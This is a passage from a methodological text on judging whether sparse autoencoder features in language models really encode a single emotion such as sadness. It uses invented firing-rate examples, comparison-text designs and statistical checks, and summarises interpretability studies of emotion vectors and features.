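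Precision also depends on how common sadness is in the collection. Suppose 1 per cent of the passages in ordinary web text are sad, 10 per cent show another emotion and 89 per cent are neutral. At the same firing rates, B's precision for sadness falls from 77 to 38 per cent, because the many neutral passages now produce slightly more firings than the sad ones. In a collection where half the texts are sad and the rest are split evenly between other emotions and neutral text, A's precision rises from 17 to 67 per cent. The likelihood ratio for sadness against other emotions is the same in all these collections if the mix of other emotions stays the same, so it is better for comparing studies.

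### One firing rate for a mixed set of emotions

Sometimes the only figure available is a single rate for a set of texts that covers several emotions. Even that limits how specific the feature can be. Let $r$ be the firing rate on the whole set, $s$ the share of texts that show the target emotion, $t$ the rate on those texts and $q$ the rate on the others. Then

$$r = s\,t + (1-s)\,q$$

and because $t$ cannot be more than 1,

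$$q \geq \frac{r-s}{1-s}$$

Suppose a "sadness" feature fires on 48 of 60 texts, with ten texts for each of six emotions, so that $r$ is 80 per cent and $s$ is 1/6. At most ten of the 48 firings can be on sad texts, so at least 38 are on the other 50, a rate of at least 76 per cent. The likelihood ratio for sadness is therefore at most 1/0.76, or about 1.3. The high overall rate counts against specificity, because a feature that fired only on sad texts could fire on at most about 17 per cent of this set.

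The same 80 per cent doesn't show that the feature fires on sad texts, since all 48 firings could be on the 50 texts that aren't sad. The minimum of 76 per cent is also an average over five emotions. A feature that fired on all ten sad texts, none of the joyful ones, and 38 of the 40 texts showing anger, fear, disgust or shame would fit both figures, but it would probably be a feature for unpleasant emotions. Separate rates for each emotion would reveal this, and they need no extra data once the texts have emotion labels.

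### Counting tokens or whole texts

Counting a whole text as active after a single firing favours long texts, and the size of the effect can be calculated. For a feature that fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently of one another, the share of $n$-token texts with at least one firing is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.5 per cent and $n$ = 200, this comes to 63 per cent. So a feature unrelated to emotion that fires at random on one token in 200 would still fire at least once in most texts of ordinary length. The Llama 3.1 8B feature that Neuronpedia labels as words for emotional states and distress fires on 0.42 per cent of tokens. If it fired at random, it would fire in 57 per cent of 200-token texts.

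A feature can look specific to an emotion only because the texts expressing that emotion are longer than the comparison texts. Suppose the sad texts are stories of 400 tokens and the neutral texts are headlines of 20. A feature that fires at random on 0.5 per cent of tokens would then fire on 87 per cent of the sad texts and 10 per cent of the neutral ones. Using texts of equal length or measuring the firing rate per token solves this problem. Scoring each text by its highest activation does not, because a longer text has more chances to contain a high value.

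Real firings are not independent, because a feature that responds to the subject of a passage tends to fire on several tokens in a row. This clustering lowers the share of texts in which the feature fires. If the random firings came in runs of five, a feature active on 0.5 per cent of tokens would fire in only about 18 per cent of 200-token texts. The formula therefore gives a rough idea of how much whole-text scoring can inflate a rate, and neutral texts of the same length give a more reliable baseline.

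### Where to set the threshold

Firing is a yes-or-no measure, and it discards the strength of the activation. An invented feature C fires on every emotional text, so at a threshold of zero it cannot distinguish sadness from anything else. Its activations are much higher on sad texts, however, and a higher threshold brings out the difference:

| Threshold | Sad texts above it | Otherwise emotional texts above it | Likelihood ratio |
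|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 96% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 80% | 4% | 20 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.5% | 60 |

C detects sadness poorly at one threshold and well at another, so a claim about its specificity has to state the threshold. The researcher also has to test the claim on texts that were not used to choose that threshold, because with enough thresholds to try, one of them will separate almost any two small sets of texts.

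The area under the ROC curve avoids this choice. It is the percentage of random pairs of one sad and one angry text in which the sad text activates the feature more strongly. A feature that doesn't distinguish the two scores 50 per cent, and one that separates them completely scores 100 per cent. However, the measure treats a small difference in strength the same as a large one, even when the feature contributes eight times as much to the reconstruction on grief as on anger.

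Graded features like this do exist, at least outside emotion. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements to classify as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and found features that were active on nearly every prompt but strongest on the coherent statements or on the contradictions. Lee recorded activations only at the last token of each prompt, so longer prompts did not give features more chances to fire. But the magnitude of the residual stream vector varied between prompts, and the activations of several of these features followed it closely, with correlations as strong as 0.91. An emotion feature could look graded for the same reason if sad texts produced larger vectors. Scaling all the vectors to the same magnitude before comparing activations would test for this.

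Another of Lee's features had the opposite profile. It fired on 9 per cent of the paradoxes and on nothing else, so its precision was perfect. But there were only 32 paradoxes, so it fired only three times. Three firings placed at random among the 85 prompts would all land on paradoxes about one time in twenty, and Lee was choosing from a dictionary of 16,384 features. The absence of firings on the other 53 prompts does not establish a rate of zero either, since a feature with a true rate of 5 per cent would miss all 53 about 7 per cent of the time. Lee used the same prompts to select and display the features, and presents them only as candidates. The same caution applies to a "sadness" feature that fires on three sad texts and nothing else.

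### Features that fire on a tenth of all tokens

Some features fire so often that they are almost certain to have a high firing rate on emotional texts. A feature that fires independently on 10 per cent of tokens will fire at least once in 99.5 per cent of 50-token texts, whatever they are about. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies features that fire on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

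Many features that fire often track properties that every text has. Some follow the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input. Others fire on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs but less on words such as "the" and "in". Near the end of the model, some promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Gao and colleagues also found position features in GPT-2 small. In its layer 8 dictionaries, the two most frequently active features were always one that grew stronger later in the input (active on about 40 per cent of tokens) and one that was stronger earlier (about 35 per cent). Both would probably have fired more often if the TopK rule had not removed their weaker activations.

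Sun and colleagues found another group of features that could more easily be mistaken for emotion features. These seem to track whatever the current passage is about, so their apparent meaning changes from one text to the next. One pair appeared to separate facts about casinos from someone's search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, the researchers steered the model towards one feature of a pair and asked a language model which feature's examples the new text resembled. The judge found 4 per cent of cases unclear for this pair when the examples came from the same input, and 71 per cent when they came from other inputs.

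A feature like this could fire throughout a story about grief because grief is the story's subject. Its examples from that story would all look sad, and it could fire at a high rate on similar stories. The same feature might also fire throughout an article about casinos. Sun and colleagues caution that such features could instead represent some general property that people find hard to recognise. Either way, coherent examples from one kind of text would not justify an emotion label.

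Sun and colleagues identified the part of the residual stream that frequently active features span, removed it from the activations and trained a new SAE. Almost no frequently active features appeared in the new dictionary, which suggests that the original ones reflected something in the language model rather than just a fault of training. The most active features also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had guessed that one member of such a pair only cancels out the other's errors, but Sun and colleagues interpret the pair as two ends of one scale. Valence would fit such a scale, with one feature for pleasant text and an opposite one for unpleasant text. Sun and colleagues describe no emotion features among their groups, but they explained fewer than half of the frequently active features they found, so a valence pair could be among the rest.

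### An "emotion space" with half the dictionary in it

The weakest possible test for an emotion feature is whether it activates above zero on any emotion word. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* shows how many features pass this test. For each of 26 emotions, the researchers started with words that people associate with the emotion's name, such as "joyful" for joy, and kept up to ten whose feature activations were most similar to those of the name. They then pooled every feature with a non-zero activation on any of those words. In layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting English "emotion space" contained 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 features.

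A feature picked at random from this dictionary therefore has an even chance of belonging to the emotion space, so membership is very weak evidence that a feature has anything to do with emotion, and even weaker evidence that it has to do with a particular one. The 26 emotion lists averaged about 1,277 features each, or roughly 33,200 entries in total, but contained only 8,249 distinct features, so each feature appeared on about four lists on average. The space was smaller in later layers of the same model, with 4,595 features at layer 20 and 2,437 at layer 31. Some of the features may simply respond to isolated English words. Making the same kind of lists for neutral subjects, such as tools and vegetables, would show how many.

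The researchers chose to accept redundant features in return for broad coverage, and as a group the features do carry information about emotion. The study used them to predict people's ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English words. Features in both the English and the Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the whole dictionary did, while features outside both spaces did worse. Part of that gap may arise because a feature that never fires on single words cannot enter either space or help predict ratings of single words.

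To steer the model's output towards fear, the researchers cut the 986 features on fear's list down to the 45 that contributed most to the activation patterns of the fear words, and added the directions of those 45 together. Increasing the strength of this combined direction made the model's sentences more fearful, according to a separate emotion classifier. Under 5 per cent of the features on the original list were enough to produce this effect, which is another sign that firing on a fear word is a poor test of whether a feature is specific to fear.

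### Why a specific feature may have a low rate

A feature can be specific to sadness even if its firing rate on sad texts is low. Feature B fires on only 40 per cent of sad texts, but the emotional texts it fires on are usually sad. A study that discards rarely active features before testing them, such as those active on under 1 per cent of texts, could lose the most specific features for rare emotions.

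B might miss sad texts because it represents something narrower, such as bereavement, or it might represent sadness but fail to fire on some sad texts for no obvious reason. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test that helps distinguish these cases. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activate a feature, without a label for the feature, and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. If B represents bereavement, the new passages should be about bereavement and B should fire on nearly all of them. If B represents sadness but misses some sad texts, it should also miss some of the new passages.

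Most of the features tested in a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B fired on most of their new passages, but a good label did not guarantee this. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on five or fewer of their ten passages, and 23 fired on two or fewer. With only ten passages per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that responds to 70 per cent of such texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 15 per cent of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 that fired on two or fewer.

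The new passages do not seem to be the problem. People who did not know where each passage came from rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that did activate it. Tian and colleagues also found almost no correlation between a feature's sensitivity and how often it fires (−0.06), so the overall firing rate on a website such as Neuronpedia says little about how many relevant texts a feature misses. Their results exclude rare features and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which together make up about 79 per cent of the features in this dictionary.

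Feature absorption is one cause of such gaps. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) traced it to the reward for sparsity in SAE training. Suppose the language model represents sadness by a direction $u$ and adds a second direction $g$ when the sadness is grief, where $u$ and $g$ are perpendicular and have length 1. An ordinary sad text then has the activation $u$, and a text about grief has $u + g$. If two features fire on the grief text, one for each direction, the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. But if the "grief" feature has the direction $u + g$, it can reproduce the activation alone with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training favours a "sadness" feature that stays inactive on grief.

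Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in artificial data with four known features. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When one feature could occur only with another, as grief occurs only with sadness in the example, the SAE's version of the more general feature stopped firing whenever the narrower one was present.

They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. One of its SAE features fires on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate, and its maximum is 1). But it does not fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires instead. That feature's direction contains a small "begins with S" component, and it activates about five times as strongly as the general feature usually does, so it supplies a similar amount of first-letter information. Switching off the "short" feature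 greatly reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After the researchers removed only the "begins with S" component from the feature's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model still represented the first letter of "short", but through the "short" feature instead of the general one.

If 60 of the 100 sad texts in the invented collection were about grief, and a "grief" feature had absorbed sadness in this way, the "sadness" feature would fire on the other 40, just as B does. A researcher can check for this by looking at which features fire on the 60 missed texts and whether those features' directions contain a component for sadness. The same check can reveal a feature for unpleasant states that looks specific to sadness only because separate features cover fear and anger. In that case, the directions of the fear and anger features would share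 a component for "unpleasant".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. First-letter features in the sparser SAEs tended to have high precision and low true-positive rates. The study probably underestimates how common absorption is, because it counted only cases in which the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had by far the largest effect. How often absorption happens with emotions is unknown. Every occurrence of "short" begins with S, but emotions are linked more loosely, and a text about grief may also express relief or anger. Because absorption benefits the SAE more when the narrower state reliably comes with the broader one, it may be less regular for emotions than for spelling.

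### Firing rates with a known right answer

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers can check firing only against somebody's judgement of the text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this limitation by making artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. Some directions could occur only with a more general one, as "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog", and others tended to occur together. The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 features on these activations and matched each SAE feature to the true direction it most resembled. Then they counted how often the two were active on the same inputs, treating the SAE feature as active whenever its value was above zero.

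The best average F1 of any SAE design was about 0.88. Precision and a true-positive rate of 0.88 each would give that score, as would perfect precision with a true-positive rate of 0.79. SAEs that activated more features per input had higher true-positive rates and lower precision. The information needed to do better was present, because simple classifiers trained with the right answers reached a precision of 0.980 and a true-positive rate of 0.968 on the 4,096 most common true features. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since each used a threshold chosen to maximise its F1 score, while the SAE features used a threshold of zero. A better threshold for the SAE features might close part of the gap.

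The classifiers also had an accuracy of 99.98 per cent. This is much higher than their precision because most features are absent from most inputs, and every correct "absent" counts towards accuracy. The same effect can inflate the accuracy of emotion features. In the collection of 1,000 texts, a "sadness" feature that never fired would be 90 per cent accurate.

When the true features in the artificial data occurred together more often, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better, but their F1 scores fell slightly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso link this to earlier findings that SAEs merge features that often occur together. An SAE might merge sadness with first-person narration in this way. F1 scores also fell when the true features varied more in strength, because weak activations were hard to distinguish from interference between overlapping directions. Faint sadness could be hard to detect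 for the same reason.

The artificial data fit the assumptions behind SAEs exactly, since every feature is a fixed direction, but real language models may not fit them. Even on the artificial data, SAE features that corresponded to a known concept missed some of its occurrences or fired when it was absent. A genuine sadness feature in a language model would probably do the same, so B's false-positive rate of 2 per cent on texts that show other emotions is no reason to reject its label.

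## Which comparison texts separate one emotion from emotional text in general?

Each kind of comparison text rules out a different explanation of a "sadness" feature. A useful test set therefore has several groups of texts, each chosen because two or more explanations predict different results for it.

### Building the test set

The table starts from the widow's sentence and gives one invented example for each group. A real test would need dozens or hundreds of texts per group.

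| Group | Example | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| sadness, not named | "My husband died in March, and I still lay the table for two." | whether the feature needs words such as "sad" |
| sadness, plain style | "Mr Hale, a widower since March, still set two places at dinner." | whether it needs a first-person, confessional style |
| sadness, another language | "Mon mari est mort en mars, et je mets encore la table pour deux." | whether it needs English wording |
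| other calm, unpleasant states | "She had sorted invoices since nine, and it was only eleven." | sadness against low-energy unpleasantness |
| tense, unpleasant states | "Someone was trying the handle of the back door again." | sadness against anything unpleasant |
| pleasant states, confessional style | "I got the job, and I danced round the kitchen in my socks." | unpleasantness against emotion or style in general |
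| neutral text on the same topic | "A relative must register the death within five days." | emotion against the subject of death |
| "sad" without sadness | "In the dictionary, 'sad' comes before 'saddle'." | meaning against spelling |

For a "sadness" feature, the most important comparison texts express calm, unpleasant states, because these are closest to sadness in valence and arousal. These texts are also the hardest to write. Loneliness is close to sadness, but most lonely texts are also sad, so boredom and weariness make cleaner comparisons. The best comparison depends on the target emotion. For a "fear" feature, anger is a closer match than sadness because fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal.

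Comparison texts also need to control for topic. If every sad text is about a death and every angry one is about a dispute with a neighbour, a feature for death will look like a feature for sadness. Texts that express different emotions about the same event avoid this problem. After a death in the family, for example, one person may grieve, another may feel relieved and a third may fear losing the house.

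A text can contain the emotion word without expressing the emotion. It can mention the word, as in the dictionary example, use it in another sense ("a sad little sandwich"), or negate it ("I'm not sad about the move"). Mentions give the clearest result. Negations are harder to interpret because people often deny being sad when somebody suspects they are, so a feature that responds to the denial may be responding to more than the word.

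The next table gives the firing rate each hypothesis predicts. The "word" column assumes a feature that detects "sad" and related words. The emotion-family hypothesis has two columns because the family could be wide or narrow.

| Texts | Word | Sadness | Calm, unpleasant states | Anything unpleasant | Any emotion | Confessional style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sadness, not named | low | high | high | high | high | high |
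| sadness, plain style | low | high | high | high | high | low |
| sadness, another language | low | high | high | high | high | high |
| boredom, weariness | low | low | high | high | high | low |
| fear, anger | low | low | low | high | high | low |
| joy, confessional style | low | low | low | low | high | high |
| neutral, same topic | low | low | low | low | low | low |
| "sad" without sadness | high | low | low | low | low | low |

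The "sadness" and "calm, unpleasant states" columns differ only in the row for boredom and weariness, so a study without such texts cannot distinguish these two hypotheses, however many other texts it uses. Only the joyful texts distinguish a feature for anything unpleasant from a feature for any emotion. None of the hypotheses predicts a high rate on neutral texts about the same topic, so a high rate there would suggest that the feature responds to the topic.

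### Reading a profile

Suppose a "sadness" feature produces these invented rates. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for sadness against each other group.

| Texts | Firing rate | Likelihood ratio for sadness |
|---|---|---|
| sadness | 88% | – |
| fear | 81% | 1.1 |
| anger | 79% | 1.1 |
| disgust | 76% | 1.2 |
| joy | 30% | 2.9 |
| neutral | 4% | 22 |

The profile best fits "anything unpleasant", because the feature separates sad texts very well from neutral ones but hardly at all from frightened, angry or disgusted ones. It also activates much more often on joyful texts than on neutral ones, so it may respond a little to emotion in general, or some of the joyful texts may contain unpleasant moments, such as a long illness before a reunion.

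More data would not justify the label. With 100 texts per group, the gap between 88 and 81 per cent could easily be due to chance, as its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −3 to +17 percentage points. With 1,000 texts per group, the interval would narrow to roughly 4 to 10 points. The higher rate for sadness would then be statistically reliable, but the likelihood ratio would still be only 1.1.

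Uncertain labels could make a specific feature look broader than it is, because a text that raters label "fear" may also be sad. Suppose the feature really responds only to sadness, firing on 88 per cent of texts that contain it and 4 per cent of those that don't. If a share $c$ of the "fear" texts also contain sadness, the rate on that group is

$$0.88\,c + 0.04\,(1-c)$$

This equals 81 per cent only if $c$ is about 0.92. Mislabelling on that scale is hard to believe, so it cannot justify keeping the "sadness" hypothesis here. The same calculation for joy gives 31 per cent, which is more plausible if many of the joyful texts are bittersweet. Asking several people to rate every text on every emotion would settle the question better than giving each text a single label, because the researchers could compare texts that are clearly sad but not frightening with texts that are clearly frightening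 but not sad.

### Same premise, different emotion

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a large matched collection of this kind and used it to find emotion vectors in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. An emotion vector is a direction computed from average activations on texts about one emotion, not an SAE feature, but most of their tests would also work on features.

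The researchers started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 premises, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and setting. Because every emotion used the same premises, topic could not easily separate one emotion from another. In one premise, a person discovers that somebody has cut down the tree they planted as a child. In a "happy" version, the tree has made way for a new wing of a children's hospital.

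Stories that share a premise can still be labeled with the wrong emotion. In one story written for "surprised", a grandfather is about to show his grandchildren the magnolia from his childhood home when he finds that it has gone. Many readers would call that story sad. Sofroniew and colleagues checked 300 of about 205,000 stories by hand, ten for each of 30 emotions.

### Subtracting what the emotions share

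To compute the vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then over all the stories for one emotion. From each of these averages they subtracted the average across emotions. A simple model shows why this step removes affective text in general. Suppose the average for emotion $e$ is

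$$m_e = b + a + s_e$$

where $b$ is what any short story adds to the activations, $a$ is what any emotional story adds, and $s_e$ is the rest. The average across emotions is $\bar{m} = b + a + \bar{s}$, so the emotion vector is

$$v_e = m_e - \bar{m} = s_e - \bar{s}$$

Both $b$ and $a$ cancel out, so a component that is equally strong in the stories for every emotion cannot be part of any emotion vector.

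Subtracting the average emotion vector does not remove valence, because only some of the emotions are unpleasant. Suppose each unpleasant emotion has a value of −1 along a valence direction and each pleasant one has +1. If the list is balanced, the average is zero and the "sad" vector stays at −1. When Sofroniew and colleagues grouped the 171 vectors by similarity, about two-thirds of the words fell into clusters of mostly unpleasant states. With that mix, the average is −1/3, so subtracting it leaves "sad" at −2/3 and "happy" at +4/3. The "sad" vector would still partly represent unpleasantness.

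The vectors do seem to have this structure. The main axis along which they differ accounts for 26 per cent of their variance and correlates with pleasantness at 0.81 for the 45 emotions with human ratings. A second axis accounts for 15 per cent and correlates with arousal at 0.66. The remaining variance, more than half of the total, could include content specific to single emotions or small groups of them. To isolate that content, a researcher could subtract the average of the neighbouring emotions instead of the average of all 171.

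The same subtraction works for an SAE feature. Suppose its average activation is 3.0 on sad texts, 2.8 across all emotions and 0.1 on neutral texts. It activates 2.9 more on sad texts than on neutral ones, but only 0.2 of that difference is specific to sadness rather than emotion in general.

Sofroniew and colleagues added a further control because the vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues about code, facts and everyday tasks, then removed from the emotion vectors the main directions that together explained half the variance in those activations. This reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token, though the main findings also held without this step.

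### Twelve scenarios and the "loving" vector

The stories that produce a vector are a poor test of it, so Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 12 messages from imaginary users, each meant to evoke one emotion without naming it. A user whose dog died that morning should activate the "sad" vector, and one who hears a burglar while their phone is running out of power should activate "afraid". The researchers measured each vector at the colon after "Assistant", immediately before the model's reply. The vectors generally matched the scenarios written for them. Some of the emotions are similar, such as fear and nervousness or sadness and guilt, so this is a harder test than a comparison with neutral text.

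But each emotion has only one scenario, and the sad one is about a bereavement, so a vector for bereavement would pass as easily as one for sadness. The messages also avoid only the name of the target emotion, so a few other emotional words remain, such as "grateful" in the "loving" scenario and "terrible" in the "guilty" one.

The "loving" vector was active in all 12 scenarios, including the burglary and the stolen credit at work. In the prediction table, an SAE feature with this profile would look like a feature for any emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest instead that the model was about to give an empathetic reply. In a separate test with eight other messages, "loving" always rose between the end of the user's message and the colon. Across the vectors, values during the reply correlated more strongly with values at the colon (0.87) than with values at the end of the user's message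 (0.59).

Alternatively, the vector may represent something broader than love, such as friendliness, or it may simply be high at the start of any reply. The 12 scenarios cannot rule out either explanation because none of them is neutral. The eight other messages provide some support for them, since one is just a remark about 3,000-year-old honey and the model's reply is friendly but not especially caring. In one long transcript, however, the vector was negative on most of the Assistant's businesslike reasoning and positive where the Assistant planned to be patient with a confused user. This is evidence against a fixed effect of the Assistant's turn, but general friendliness would explain both results as well as love does. A better comparison would use routine requests, such as converting miles to kilometres, with replies written in both a warm and a curt tone.

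Researchers should report how often an SAE feature fires on the text itself separately from how often it fires at the start of a reply. Within a text, a feature for affection might fire only on affectionate passages, but it might also fire before every sympathetic reply. Researchers who pooled the two positions would call it a general emotion feature.

### Changing one number or one word

Matched pairs of texts can hold almost everything constant. In one template that Sofroniew and colleagues used, a user has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. Only the number of milligrams changes, from a safe dose to a dangerous one, so length, style and vocabulary stay practically the same. A feature that responded only to words such as "pain" would activate equally for both doses.

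In one such pair, a user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol feels great and wants more. The two doses made no clear difference in the model's early layers. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, especially at the colon before the reply, even though the user's words are cheerful in both versions.

This is good evidence that the vector isn't just detecting particular words, but it doesn't show that the vector is specific to fear, because an overdose is also urgent, medically serious and unpleasant. Templates for other emotions would help. Changing the age in "My brother died at the age of 94" to 19 should make the text sadder without making it much more frightening. If a "fear" feature rises with the dose but not with this change, it is probably tracking more than unpleasantness. Testing a "fear" feature and a "sadness" feature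 on both templates would show whether each responds mainly to its own emotion.

A pair can also differ early and then continue with identical words. In another example, a user says their ten-year marriage is going either really well or really badly, then announces an anniversary party in the same words. On those shared words, activation of the "happy" vector barely differed between the two versions in early layers, but the difference persisted in late layers. Spelling cannot explain this gap because the tokens are identical.

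The effect of negation also depended on the layer. At the emotion word itself, early layers responded similarly whether or not the user was feeling the emotion, but by the late layers, the response to the negated version had fallen almost to zero. A result from one layer therefore shouldn't be generalized to the whole model, since an SAE trained on an early layer may contain mostly features for emotional words even if later layers represent the emotion of the whole passage.

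### Testing on texts from another source

When researchers hold out texts to test a feature, they have to keep matched texts on the same side of the split. If they choose the feature using the sad version of a story and test it on the frightened version, details of the shared premise can leak into the test set.

Even a careful split may not be enough if one model wrote all the texts. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character felt one of 15 emotions, sometimes without showing it. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71 to 83 per cent in four of the five conditions and 39 per cent in the other, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect the classifier had learned quirks of the training dialogues. The held-out dialogues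 would have had the same quirks.

The vectors computed from stories did better. Each vector activated most strongly on passages illustrating the right emotion when tested on a large collection of documents and conversations not used to build the vectors. The same problem could affect a "sadness" feature chosen using stories from one language model, particularly if that model often ends sad stories in the rain. Novels, letters and forum posts written by people would be a safer final test.

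### Searching thousands of features

A search through a whole dictionary will find some features that look specific to one emotion by chance. If a researcher tests 16,384 features on ten sad texts and ten frightened ones, and each feature fires on a random five of the 20, then each has about a 1.6 per cent chance of firing on five sad texts and no frightened ones. Roughly 270 features would do so. The best ten of these would look like convincing sadness features, even though they fired at random.

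The simplest remedy is to search for features on one set of texts and test a short list of them on another. If the short list has 50 features, a significance threshold of 0.001 for each keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 per cent.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a different method, called knockoffs, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It creates an artificial copy of every feature. The copies have the same pattern of correlations as the originals, but no link of their own to the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the labels from originals and copies together, and a feature counts as a discovery only if its weight exceeds its copy's by a set margin. If a feature has no real link to the labels, its copy is equally likely to have the larger weight. The number of copies whose weights exceed their originals' by the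 same margin therefore estimates the number of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar applied this to a small model, Pythia 70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 of the 512 features tested, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries, or about 13 features. The guarantee is approximate because the copies come from a normal distribution, whereas SAE activations contain many exact zeros.

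A feature can pass this test without being specific to one emotion. The labels were "positive" and "negative", so the method tested only whether a feature helps to predict sentiment. The highest-ranked feature fired on 74 per cent of the sentences. If the labels were "sad" and "neutral", a feature that responds to anything unpleasant would still be a true discovery, and no correction for the number of tests would remove it. To isolate sadness, the labels would have to contrast it with a similar emotion, such as fear. Enkhbayar also tested only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which may have excluded rare features that are specific to one emotion.

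### Features that are exclusive by selection

Another mistake is to select features for a property and then report that property as a finding. Suppose a researcher collects two stories for each of 12 emotions. Most features that fire on one story also fire on the others, so the overall pattern of SAE activations is very similar for all 12 emotions. The researcher then keeps only the features that fire on just one emotion's stories, and finds that the 12 resulting sets do not overlap and that the cosine similarity between any two is zero.

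The feature selection guarantees a cosine similarity of zero between the two emotions. Cosine similarity is based on multiplying the two emotions' values for each feature and adding the products. After the selection, at least one of the two values is always zero, so every product is zero. Shuffling the emotion labels among the 24 stories before selecting the features would give the same result.

With so few stories, many of the selected features may have nothing to do with emotion. If only one story mentions a violin and that story is sad, a feature for violins counts as exclusive to sadness. A lack of overlap in the original stories is therefore not evidence of emotion-specific features. To test for them, the researcher could keep the 12 sets fixed, record the features on several hundred new stories, and count how many still respond mainly to the emotion they were selected for. Repeating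 the procedure with shuffled labels would show how many to expect by chance. A clearly higher count with the real labels would be evidence that some features are emotion-specific.

### Angry speech and neutral speech

A well-controlled comparison can still leave out the most important group. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 features on IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech system that uses a language model. The SAE's features represent how a sentence will sound, so they are not directly comparable to features for written text, but the method of choosing them would work for either.

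The researchers had the system speak the same bland sentences, such as one about a train stopping at a station, in an angry, happy, sad or neutral way. They kept the voice the same and changed only the recording that set the emotional style. They scored each feature by taking the share of utterances with the target emotion on which it fired and subtracting the same share for neutral utterances. The top six features for anger all scored 1, the maximum, because they fired on every angry utterance and no neutral one.

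This rules out the words and the speaker's voice as explanations, but not other emotions. A feature for loud or agitated speech could also score 1 for anger, even though it would fire on happy or frightened speech too. Some features seem to track components of expression. Steering with one of the selected features raised the average pitch by 23 hertz and increased the energy of the voice, and either change could suit excitement as well as anger.

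Du and colleagues found no overlap among the top six features for anger, happiness and sadness. This is weaker evidence that the features are specific to one emotion than it seems, because a feature that scored 1 for anger and 0.9 for happiness could easily be in the top six for anger and miss the top six for happiness, yet be nearly useless for telling the two apart. The scores of all 18 features for all three emotions would show whether this happened. Subtracting the rate on happy or sad speech instead of neutral speech would be better still, and the researchers already had the utterances to do it. Adding fear would also help, because it is closer to anger in both valence and arousal than happiness or sadness is.

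They also tested whether the features affect how the speech sounds, by adding the directions of the six selected features while the system spoke neutral sentences. The table compares this with adding six random features and with adding the average difference between emotional and neutral activations. The first three columns of numbers give an automatic measure of similarity to real recordings of the target emotion. The last gives 20 listeners' average rating of how accurately the speech expressed that emotion.

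| Direction added | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Listeners' rating (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six selected features | 0.912 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 3.22 |
| six random features | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.858 | 1.82 |
| average difference from neutral | 0.910 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 3.10 |

Random features scored nearly as well as the selected ones on the automatic measure for anger and sadness, but listeners rated the random features far lower. The ratings are good evidence that the selected features encode emotional expression. They do not show that the anger features encode only anger, because listeners judging how angry a voice sounds might also give a high rating to one that is generally more agitated.

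### Inserting cue words

The texts that use "sad" without sadness can show that a feature responds to that word rather than to the emotion, but a feature may also depend on words that the researcher didn't think of. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed a way to find such words. They studied features for reasoning, but the problem is the same. Step-by-step reasoning often contains words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature for those words would look like a reasoning feature.

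For each combination of model, layer and dataset, one study took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. It found the tokens on which each feature was most active, then inserted three of those tokens into web texts that contained no reasoning. Other versions of the test inserted short phrases, or the tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features became measurably more active, including those with only small effects. In the three main models, 23 to 66 per cent of the features showed large effects.

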